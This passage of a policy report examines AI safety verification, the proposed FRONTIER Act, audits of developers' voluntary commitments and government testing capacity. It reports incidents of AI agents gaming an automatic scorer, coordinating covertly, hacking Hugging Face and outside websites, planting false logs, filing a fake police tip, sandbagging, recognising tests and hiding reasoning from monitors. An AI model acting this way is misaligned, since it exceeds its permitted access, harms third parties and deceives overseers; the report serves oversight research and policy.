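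The verifier would therefore perform the threshold check, which the White House accord leaves out and California's SB 53 leaves to the company. But the bill's standard differs from the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to keep risks below a threshold whatever the model's benefits. Under the bill, a verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could disagree widely about this, since one might expect the model to speed up drug discovery far more than the other does.

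The verifier can demand unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems. Its regular reports then follow a timetable:

- At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same moment.
- Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
- Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
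- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

Transformer noted that the June draft would not force developers to follow their auditors' recommendations. The FRONTIER Act doesn't directly force them to either, but it requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. A developer that refuses to hire a verifier or grant access would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, but within 30 days of receiving the verifier's report, the developer would have to send the government a summary of the report's findings, including the verifier's opinion on whether the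 developer's response was adequate.

| | AVERI's proposal | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses | An accreditation programme under a non-profit with government-approved standards | California's Government Operations Agency | An under secretary of commerce (CAISI in the June draft) |
| What the verifier can see | Models, training and computing records, decisions and staff, with more access at higher levels | Whatever the developer agrees to | Unredacted records, staff and systems |
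| Who pays | The developer, until someone finds a better model | Presumably a developer that volunteers | The developer |
| Who is liable | Auditors have protection for good-faith work that follows best practice | Ordinary law applies | The verifier is immune, except for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone |
| Status | Research proposal of January 2026 | Law, in effect from 1 January 2027 | In a House committee in September 2026 |

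OpenAI supports the federal bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company may have more than one motive, because, according to BillTrack50, the bill would also override state laws on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more critical of the bill.

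LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committees over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

No licensed verifier has examined a frontier developer yet. The closest thing to a trial came after the break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI let outsiders study what its agents had done.

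In early July 2026 OpenAI gave a hacking test to tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that could not solve theirs looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another and set up a shared message board. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know this was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

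*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a visit to OpenAI's offices by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators had planned to stay for two days. When they pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and the number of transcripts they could read grew from about 285 to about 1,300. The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

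They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and seemed less focused on stealing the answers. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents planted false records of their own actions, though these were all small tests that were easy to spot.

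The investigators could also check some of what OpenAI gave them. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor who receives only a company's summary could not run this test.

Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. The material was far too long for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying but could not rule that out.

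The agreement with OpenAI did not cover other questions. The investigators did not assess whether the company's safeguards had worked, how far the agents' intrusion went, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's own inquiry and repairs were adequate. They did not examine similar message boards that agents had used since May, or the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and they did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication. Nobody asked METR whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework.

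OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They stood by their findings, but admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

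Commenters under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the investigation's value. One praised the investigators' work but argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had editorial control. Another found it much better than having only the company's version. Both have a point. The published findings are embarrassing enough to show that OpenAI did not use its control to suppress the main facts, but the company had decided beforehand which facts the investigators could look for.

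The FRONTIER Act would change several of these terms for the largest developers. The government would receive the verifier's report at the same time as the company, before anyone could negotiate over the wording. The company could still redact the published copy, but the attorney general could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction that looked too broad. The verifier would have to describe any important limit on its access. The commerce official in charge could also order a special assessment after an incident, so the developer would no longer decide whether to bring in outsiders. METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

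### Keeping the verifiers honest

METR's admission bears on the fear that verifiers will come to serve their clients. METR had taken no fee, so the pressure it described came from needing the company's permission to return. A legal right of access would relieve that pressure, but the verifier would face financial pressure if the company also chose and paid it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer cannot make the annual auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither party may hold a financial interest in the other. The Commerce Department would write the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers. A developer could still replace a strict verifier with a more lenient one when the contract ends.

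Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms that make it harder for developers to shop around for an auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. A stronger remedy is to stop developers from choosing their auditors at all. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this approach on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked again. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. A regulator could easily copy the central fund, but random assignment needs several verifiers able to examine the same company.

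There may not be several licensed verifiers. METR and Redwood sent three people to study about a week of activity, and a licensed verifier would have to watch a whole company all year. The FRONTIER Act allows for a slow start by delaying the duty to retain a verifier until a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. It also lets verifiers subcontract specialist work. Brundage and colleagues also propose consortia, and automation wherever feasible. METR's experience suggests that automation will help a great deal with volume but will need much closer checking than three people could manage. Recruitment is harder because the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, which employs many of the people with the right skills.

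Fathom (2026), which campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build "a competitive marketplace". Competition could lower prices and improve methods, but it could also reward the most lenient verifier. That happened with credit-rating agencies, which were registered with the US government and were paid by the banks whose products they rated. They gave top ratings to thousands of mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

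The FRONTIER Act's main safeguard against this is that the government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers good reason to report problems. It may also encourage them to make more recommendations than any developer could carry out, because each one could later help them defend their licence.

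Lawsuits would add little pressure on verifiers, because the FRONTIER Act would shield them from claims over an AI catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct. Supporters of this immunity can argue that no small firm would take the work if one catastrophe could bankrupt it, and injured people could still sue the developer. Courts elsewhere have treated such bodies more strictly. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a private body with public authority to certify medical devices, approved its quality system. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The Act would block a comparable claim against an AI verifier.

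That leaves the licensing office to do most of the disciplining of verifiers, and it would need enough experts of its own to recognise a poor assessment. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI to do this and its other work. Transformer reported that House members tried to get closer to that amount through a separate bill, but a spending ceiling limited them to $20 million.

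## Do companies keep safety promises that nobody enforces?

Licensing offices and compulsory audits cost money, and there would be little point in having them if developers kept their promises anyway. The oldest joint promises are now more than three years old, so outsiders have had time to compare them with what the companies did. The results vary a great deal between companies and depend on how one treats promises that a company rewrote before having to act on them.

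### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the eight White House commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. For example, the commitment on protecting model weights became three indicators covering cybersecurity, detection of insider threats and limits on which staff can access the weights.

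Two of the researchers separately judged each company on each indicator, 480 judgements in all. They used only what the company had published by the end of 2024, such as system cards, policies and blog posts, and gave a point only if this material showed the company had done what it promised. They agreed 76% of the time and settled the other 117 cases in discussion with their co-authors.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13%. The average was about 53%, although the paper and its published abstract give slightly different figures.

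The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing information with the government, because of their 2024 testing agreements with what is now CAISI. The best result, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is misleading because half the companies made no such models and so could hardly fail.

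Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, so a company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it gets the same zero in this study as one that guards them badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that disclosing all security measures could make them less effective. The problem is worse for information shared with governments, much of which is supposed to stay confidential. OpenAI's score of 83% therefore means that it published evidence for 25 of 30 items. It may have kept more of its promises than that, or failed to keep some in practice despite the published evidence.

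The scoring was generous in one respect, because the researchers gave a company credit for a helpful step even when its other conduct worked against that step. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

Some companies have published more favourable accounts of their own records. Meta argued that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws but did not specify that the scheme covers its AI systems. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied, and the magazine's findings largely agreed with the later scores.

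The study cannot establish whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Because the second group signed only two months later, Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices already fit the commitments better.

### Who published a safety framework

One of the Seoul promises is much easier to check. Every signatory undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of the 16 original signatories, several of which had published in the last days before the summit. Magic and Nvidia, which had only just joined, also had one. METR's list showed the same twelve in December 2025:

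| Status in December 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing of the kind | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Six of the original 16 companies therefore broke a clear promise with a set deadline and suffered no penalty. Some had an excuse. Inflection had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft before the Seoul summit, and IBM and Samsung were not competing to build the most capable models. Mistral and Zhipu lacked that excuse because they were trying to compete. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it must give the AI Office a framework, though it may not have to publish it.

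The published frameworks also differ in how much of the Seoul text they cover. The central promise is to halt a model whose risks stay too high. To carry it out, a framework needs thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development. According to METR's December 2025 comparison, nine frameworks had thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three.

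Even that count overstates what companies have promised, because METR recorded whether each element was present but not how firmly the company had committed to it. xAI's framework, for example, lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

### Which governments advised on the thresholds?

The most direct test of the Seoul clause on "trusted actors" is to check whether the frameworks name a government that gave input on the thresholds. No company names one in the general passages on thresholds and accountability that METR collected from the twelve frameworks. METR printed extracts, so a company could have named a government elsewhere, but a reader would expect to find it in those passages.

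The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI involve governments as recipients of information about thresholds that the companies have already set. In the version METR quoted, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the company's second level of protection. Google DeepMind aims to share information with the authorities if a model reaches one of its thresholds and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public. xAI may contact law enforcement about an imminent threat.

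G42 promises to work with government agencies to "help shape emerging standards", which is closer to advising the government. Magic says it will develop its tests with input from "relevant experts" but does not identify them.

Governments may still have given advice. Anthropic was working with American nuclear officials in 2024, and a company may have good reasons to keep such officials' advice secret. But it could name the agency it consulted and the thresholds the agency commented on without revealing the advice. Until companies do so, outsiders cannot tell whether they have kept this part of the Seoul commitments.

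### Early access and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Disputes over access began soon after the first AI summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that AI firms agreed at Bletchley in November 2023 to let UK AISI test their models before deployment. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* describes a looser promise by eight companies to "deepen" access to future models before release. A company could keep the looser promise without giving access to any particular model before its release.

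In April 2024, Politico reported, citing unnamed people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta had not given UK AISI access to their forthcoming models, and that Anthropic had not let the institute test the models released that March. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very hard to do. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a separate tester in every country. By the end of the year, UK AISI had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, so those two companies had delayed access rather than refused it.

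Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and made the model free to use within days. It published a short model card, Google's name for a system card, on 16 April and a fuller version on 28 April, almost five weeks after the release. The fuller version disclosed that the model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks in Google DeepMind's framework, though not the threshold itself. People who defend computer systems could have used that information when the model was released.

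In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was honouring its public commitments and that UK AISI was among the outsiders who had tested the model, but acknowledged that it had given the institute the model only after release. A Google manager had earlier explained the missing report by saying the March version was experimental.

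Google can reasonably argue that it kept to the wording of its commitments. The 2023 commitments called for reports on significant new models, and the Seoul commitments called for openness about how each company carries out its promises, but neither set a deadline for a report on a particular model. The parliamentarians have the better argument about the purpose of the commitments, because a safety report is most useful before millions of people start using the model, and calling a product experimental does not make it less available. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish the report "before, or concurrently with" a new model's deployment.

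When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it announced that it had given UK AISI early access. The letter may have contributed to that, but so may new laws. The EU's duties had taken effect in August, and Newsom had signed SB 53 in September.

### Breaking a promise and rewriting it

A company breaks a promise if it acts against the text in force at the time, so it can avoid a breach by changing the text first. The Seoul commitments allow such changes as long as the company explains them publicly. An outsider who counts only breaches will therefore miss much of how the frameworks have changed.

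Most of the clear breaches on record concern deadlines and documents. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that xAI had missed the deadline, and xAI published the new version in August. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days later than its policy required. That delay probably harmed nobody, and the public knows about it only because Anthropic checked its own compliance and reported the lapse.

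In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. By then the company had disbanded the team. OpenAI could point out that most of the four years remained, and nobody outside the company could see how it had divided its computing power.

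The frameworks' main rules have changed mostly through revision, and the revisions went in both directions:

| Developer | Looser | Stricter or wider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Extended the interval between routine tests from three months to six (October 2024); narrowed which insiders its security standard must stop (May 2025); gave up its unconditional promise to pause (February 2026) | Added regular public reports on the risks of its models (February 2026) |
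| OpenAI | Made outside checks of its test results conditional; stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger; allowed itself to adjust safeguards in response to rivals (all April 2025) | Introduced separate reports on whether safeguards work (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Dropped fixed intervals for testing (February 2025) | Added thresholds for harmful manipulation and for models that resist human control (September 2025) |

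On May 14, 2025, a change took effect that meant Anthropic's security standard no longer had to protect against some insiders who already have access to the systems that handle model weights. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic recorded the change in its public log, as its policy required, and there is a case for it, because stopping a determined employee with legitimate access is far harder than stopping an ordinary criminal. But the original rule did little to restrain Anthropic, since the company relaxed it shortly before it first applied.

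The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, provided for qualified, independent third parties to audit the results of the company's tests. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI works with outside evaluators only if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The company has done more than it promised since then, often using outside testers, including for GPT-6 Astra.

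All three companies have in some form made their safety commitments depend on what competitors do, and this change has the widest consequences. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic was the last to make the change. From 2023 it had promised to pause training if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place, but the February 2026 version of its policy separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to bind the company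 unilaterally while competitors pressed ahead.

Kaplan's argument has some force, because the public may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one doesn't. But the argument applied just as much in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and the company had presented its policy partly as an example for rivals to follow. The revisions support the claim by advocates of legislation that competition weakens promises that bind only the companies willing to make them.

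No developer is publicly known to have released a model while admitting both that it was over a threshold and that the required safeguards were missing. In the nearest case, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, whether the company broke its commitment depends on how one reads an ambiguous sentence in its framework. The lack of a clear case is mildly encouraging, but one would expect the same even if breaches had occurred, because the decisions and logs that would reveal them stay inside the company.

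### Anthropic's search of its own records

A company may inspect itself and publish what it finds even when nobody else can inspect it. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes what the company's Claude models did on real websites. The models exploited basic software flaws to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

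In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, presenting itself as someone who might know something about a killing. The police learned of the tip from Anthropic and then found it in their records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator.

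Over the summer, after other developers' models had broken into outside systems, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a group of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

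Few companies in any industry search their own records on that scale and publish the embarrassing results. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident probably didn't require Anthropic to report any of the October cases to California, and none of its earlier voluntary commitments clearly required it either. By the end of August, Anthropic had also built an automated filter that stops a model from trying to escape a test and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In October it turned off internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

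The delays count against relying on such searches:

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it informed those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Visa applications to the State Department | May and August | Late September | 8 October |

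Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent a fake murder tip to the Philadelphia police, and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). A strict duty to report would have shortened only the nine days, since noticing the tip sooner would have required someone to watch the tests as they ran.

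Anthropic also chose what to tell the public. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave fewer details than it otherwise would have. It judged for itself that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The Philadelphia police could check its account against their own records, and the facts matched, although they took the incident more seriously than Anthropic did. Readers can't do this for organisations they can't identify. The White House, the State Department and the police already knew about some of the cases when Anthropic published, so the news might have come out anyway.

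Outsiders also contributed to what Anthropic found and published. The January break-in came to light because METR was going to read the transcripts. On 4 August, UK AISI became the first to report what Mythos 5 had done in the institute's hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October alongside an independent report, reports that the model had gone beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI was partly reporting its own mistake, since it had deliberately left internet access on, but it didn't need Anthropic to discover anything before it published.

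Comparing developers by what they disclose is risky. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, and a developer that disclosed none might have safer models or might not have looked for such behaviour. If journalists and regulators treat every disclosure as proof of bad conduct, companies will have a reason to search less thoroughly.

### Independent scorecards

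Several groups have graded developers since the White House study. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Few stated in numbers how much risk the company would accept, or exactly what would make it pause development.

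These figures are much lower than OpenAI's 83% because they measure how good the promises were, whereas Wang and colleagues measured whether companies had shown that they kept them. A developer with a vague framework could do well on Wang's measure and badly on the later one, which is a reason not to quote either number alone. The later assessment's standard is also demanding, since nuclear engineers had decades to develop methods for estimating the chance of an accident, and AI developers have little data for such estimates.

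The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against an uncontrolled race to build more powerful AI, publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety. In December 2025, its panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies, including xAI and Meta, grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems smarter than people. When an earlier edition came out in July 2025, Google DeepMind said its safety work went well beyond what the index captured. That is probably true, because the panel relied on public material and companies' answers to a questionnaire.

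The Foundation Model Transparency Index, some of whose researchers also worked on the White House study, found that companies had become less open. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The companies and questions changed between the two editions, so the fall somewhat overstates the trend. But it is still a bad sign for a system in which public disclosure is the main thing outsiders can check.

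### What changed before any law required it

Despite the gaps, voluntary promises spread safety frameworks quickly. Before the Seoul summit, METR counted three companies with detailed policies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), and ten months later there were twelve. No law yet required them. Government testing of unreleased models also began by agreement in 2024.

Legislators then built on the companies' frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, a rule that would have been hard to draft before frameworks existed. The early frameworks also let companies try different methods and gave critics something specific to compare.

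It is hard to say how much the promises themselves led companies to write safety frameworks. The EU had agreed its AI Act before the Seoul summit, and California's legislature spent the summer of 2024 debating SB 1047, so companies had good reason to expect that a government would soon require a framework. Writing one is also the easiest part of the Seoul commitments, because it takes a few people some months, whereas holding back a finished model can make a company lose its lead.

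The deadline seems to have mattered. Several companies published in the week before the Paris summit, when ministers and journalists were about to ask for the documents. After the summit, the pressure faded, and METR's count stayed at twelve for the rest of the year.

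## Can a government see enough to judge a developer?

Outside evaluators who score developers have to rely mostly on what the companies publish. Government testers see more, because developers give them access to models and documents that the public never gets. Whether that is enough to judge if a company kept its promises depends on what the company shows the testers, how much time they have and how many of them there are.

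### Levels of access

The table lists six kinds of access, from the least revealing to the most. The last two columns show which of these UK AISI and CAISI have had, according to public accounts, including two that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025. Either body may have had more access under secret arrangements.

| Access | What a verifier could conclude | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
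| The public product | Whether the safeguards resist an ordinary attacker | Yes | Yes |
| A version with safeguards removed | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Yes, from OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, from Anthropic |
| The model's written reasoning | Why the model acted as it did, if the reasoning is honest | Yes, for GPT-6 Astra | No public account for closed models |
| The weights | Whether the model has abilities it does not show | Only for models that anyone can download | Only for models that anyone can download |
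| Internal documents and staff | Whether the company acted on its results | Some documents about safeguards | Some documents about safeguards |
| Models used only inside the company | Whether the company keeps its promises during development | Test attacks on developers' internal monitors | No public account |

When a model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, a tester who has only the public product often can't tell whether the model is capable of explaining it. Developers therefore make versions that comply with nearly every request. Testers need these versions for the measurement check, because a threshold concerns what a model could do for someone who has got past its refusals. They still need the finished product for the safeguard check.

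A model's written reasoning helps explain behaviour that looks bad. When Astra attacked targets outside its exercise, UK AISI could read the model's reasoning to see whether it had considered that the targets might be fake. If the institute had seen only the actions, it would have had to guess.

A tester who has a model's weights can run almost any experiment on it, such as training it a little further to bring out a hidden ability. Researchers from UK AISI and elsewhere tested how much this access helps in a study published in December 2025. One team trained several models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify those. Questioning the models from outside did not work, because the underperformers imitated weaker models convincingly. A small amount of extra training consistently brought out their full ability. But it sometimes also raised the scores of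 models that were not underperforming on purpose, so it could produce false accusations.

Companies have a good reason not to share model weights, since each extra copy could be stolen. A developer could instead run a government's experiments on its own machines, if the testers could confirm that it ran them faithfully. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* listed secure methods for fine-tuning models (training them further) among the tools the institute might develop.

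Checking whether a developer took an action it promised depends mainly on access to documents and staff. The documents that Anthropic shared with the two institutes in 2025 described how its safeguards worked and where they were weak. That information would help someone attack the safeguards, but it wouldn't show whether managers had paused a training run. The METR and Redwood investigators who spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in 2026 had more contact with a developer's staff than either institute has publicly described.

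Access that depends on goodwill can also stop suddenly. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to give UK AISI the new models until American officials had tested them. The administration had reversed that decision by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). UK AISI had no legal right to the models, so before the reversal it could do little except test the public versions.

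### Money, staff and findings

CAISI has roughly 30 staff and UK AISI has three times as many, according to Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Published figures for CAISI's annual funding range from $10 million to about $15 million because some leave out a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer counts the loan, $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, as $5 million a year over two years.

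The same difference explains why comparisons with Britain disagree. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only the $10 million and puts it at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget. Transformer includes the loan and puts the British budget at almost six times the US center's. Both calculations put UK AISI's budget at between $80 million and $90 million a year.

The gap is about to widen, because in October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is about $161 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers. Even spread over four years, the increase alone would be more than twice CAISI's current annual budget. Both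 budgets are small compared with the companies'. Anthropic, for example, took in $15 million about every two hours in the third quarter.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping people. In the summer, Transformer described CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington and named Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety. Gold's later article calls Christiano a former adviser to the centre. After the White House removed Collin Burns in April, his replacement resigned within months. ABC News reported in November that the head of CAISI's parent institute had since also been serving as acting director.

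UK AISI has also published far more than CAISI in 2026, partly because officials told CAISI to pause its reports. UK AISI reported, for example, that freely downloadable models trail the leading models at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It also published a large study in the journal *Science* of how AI models persuade people.

CAISI's testing may be good even though its public record is thin. In 2025, OpenAI credited the centre with finding two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken over the session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI is also better placed than anyone abroad to run some tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave Gold the example of checking whether a model knows classified information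 and might leak it. He thought the government had not used CAISI "to its fullest potential".

### Why a good test can still mislead

Testers rarely have enough time. The June executive order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, and some experiments now take a large part of that. A tester who repeated Astra's 41-hour attack on a browser could finish about 17 attempts in that time, running them one after another. Running many copies at once would be faster if the developer supplied the computing power, but someone would still have to read the results. Attempts will take longer as models take on longer tasks, so a period that was long enough for question-and-answer tests may be too short for testing an agent that works for days.

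Extending the testing window would make hospitals and banks wait longer for a model that could help them find flaws in their own systems, and it would put a developer's unreleased product in more places. A better way to save time might be to start before the model is finished, since testers can build the exercises and agree on the pass marks during training.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is poor evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 by suppressing the internal activity associated with noticing that a situation was artificial, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. That experiment requires access to the model's internals, which no government is publicly known to have for a closed model.

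Testers can also make their exercises more realistic. The most realistic material comes from records of real work, like the coding tasks that OpenAI replayed to test Astra, and developers hold nearly all of these records. UK AISI had to build an artificial environment instead, with flaws that Astra could spot. A government might therefore gain more from the right to replay a company's records than from another month of access to the model.

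Reading a model's reasoning used to be a fairly good way to notice that it had recognised a test, but that may be changing. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the companies' most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, access to written reasoning will become less useful for the most advanced models, where it matters most.

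Finally, test results go out of date, as those from UK AISI's first test of Mythos Preview did within weeks. A company can also make an unchanged model more capable by giving it better tools or helper agents. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse whenever the version or the tools change. If the same rule applied to government tests, someone would have to repeat them after each change. With three launches from two companies on a single day in September, a staff of 30 could easily spend all its time testing new models and never retest the old ones.

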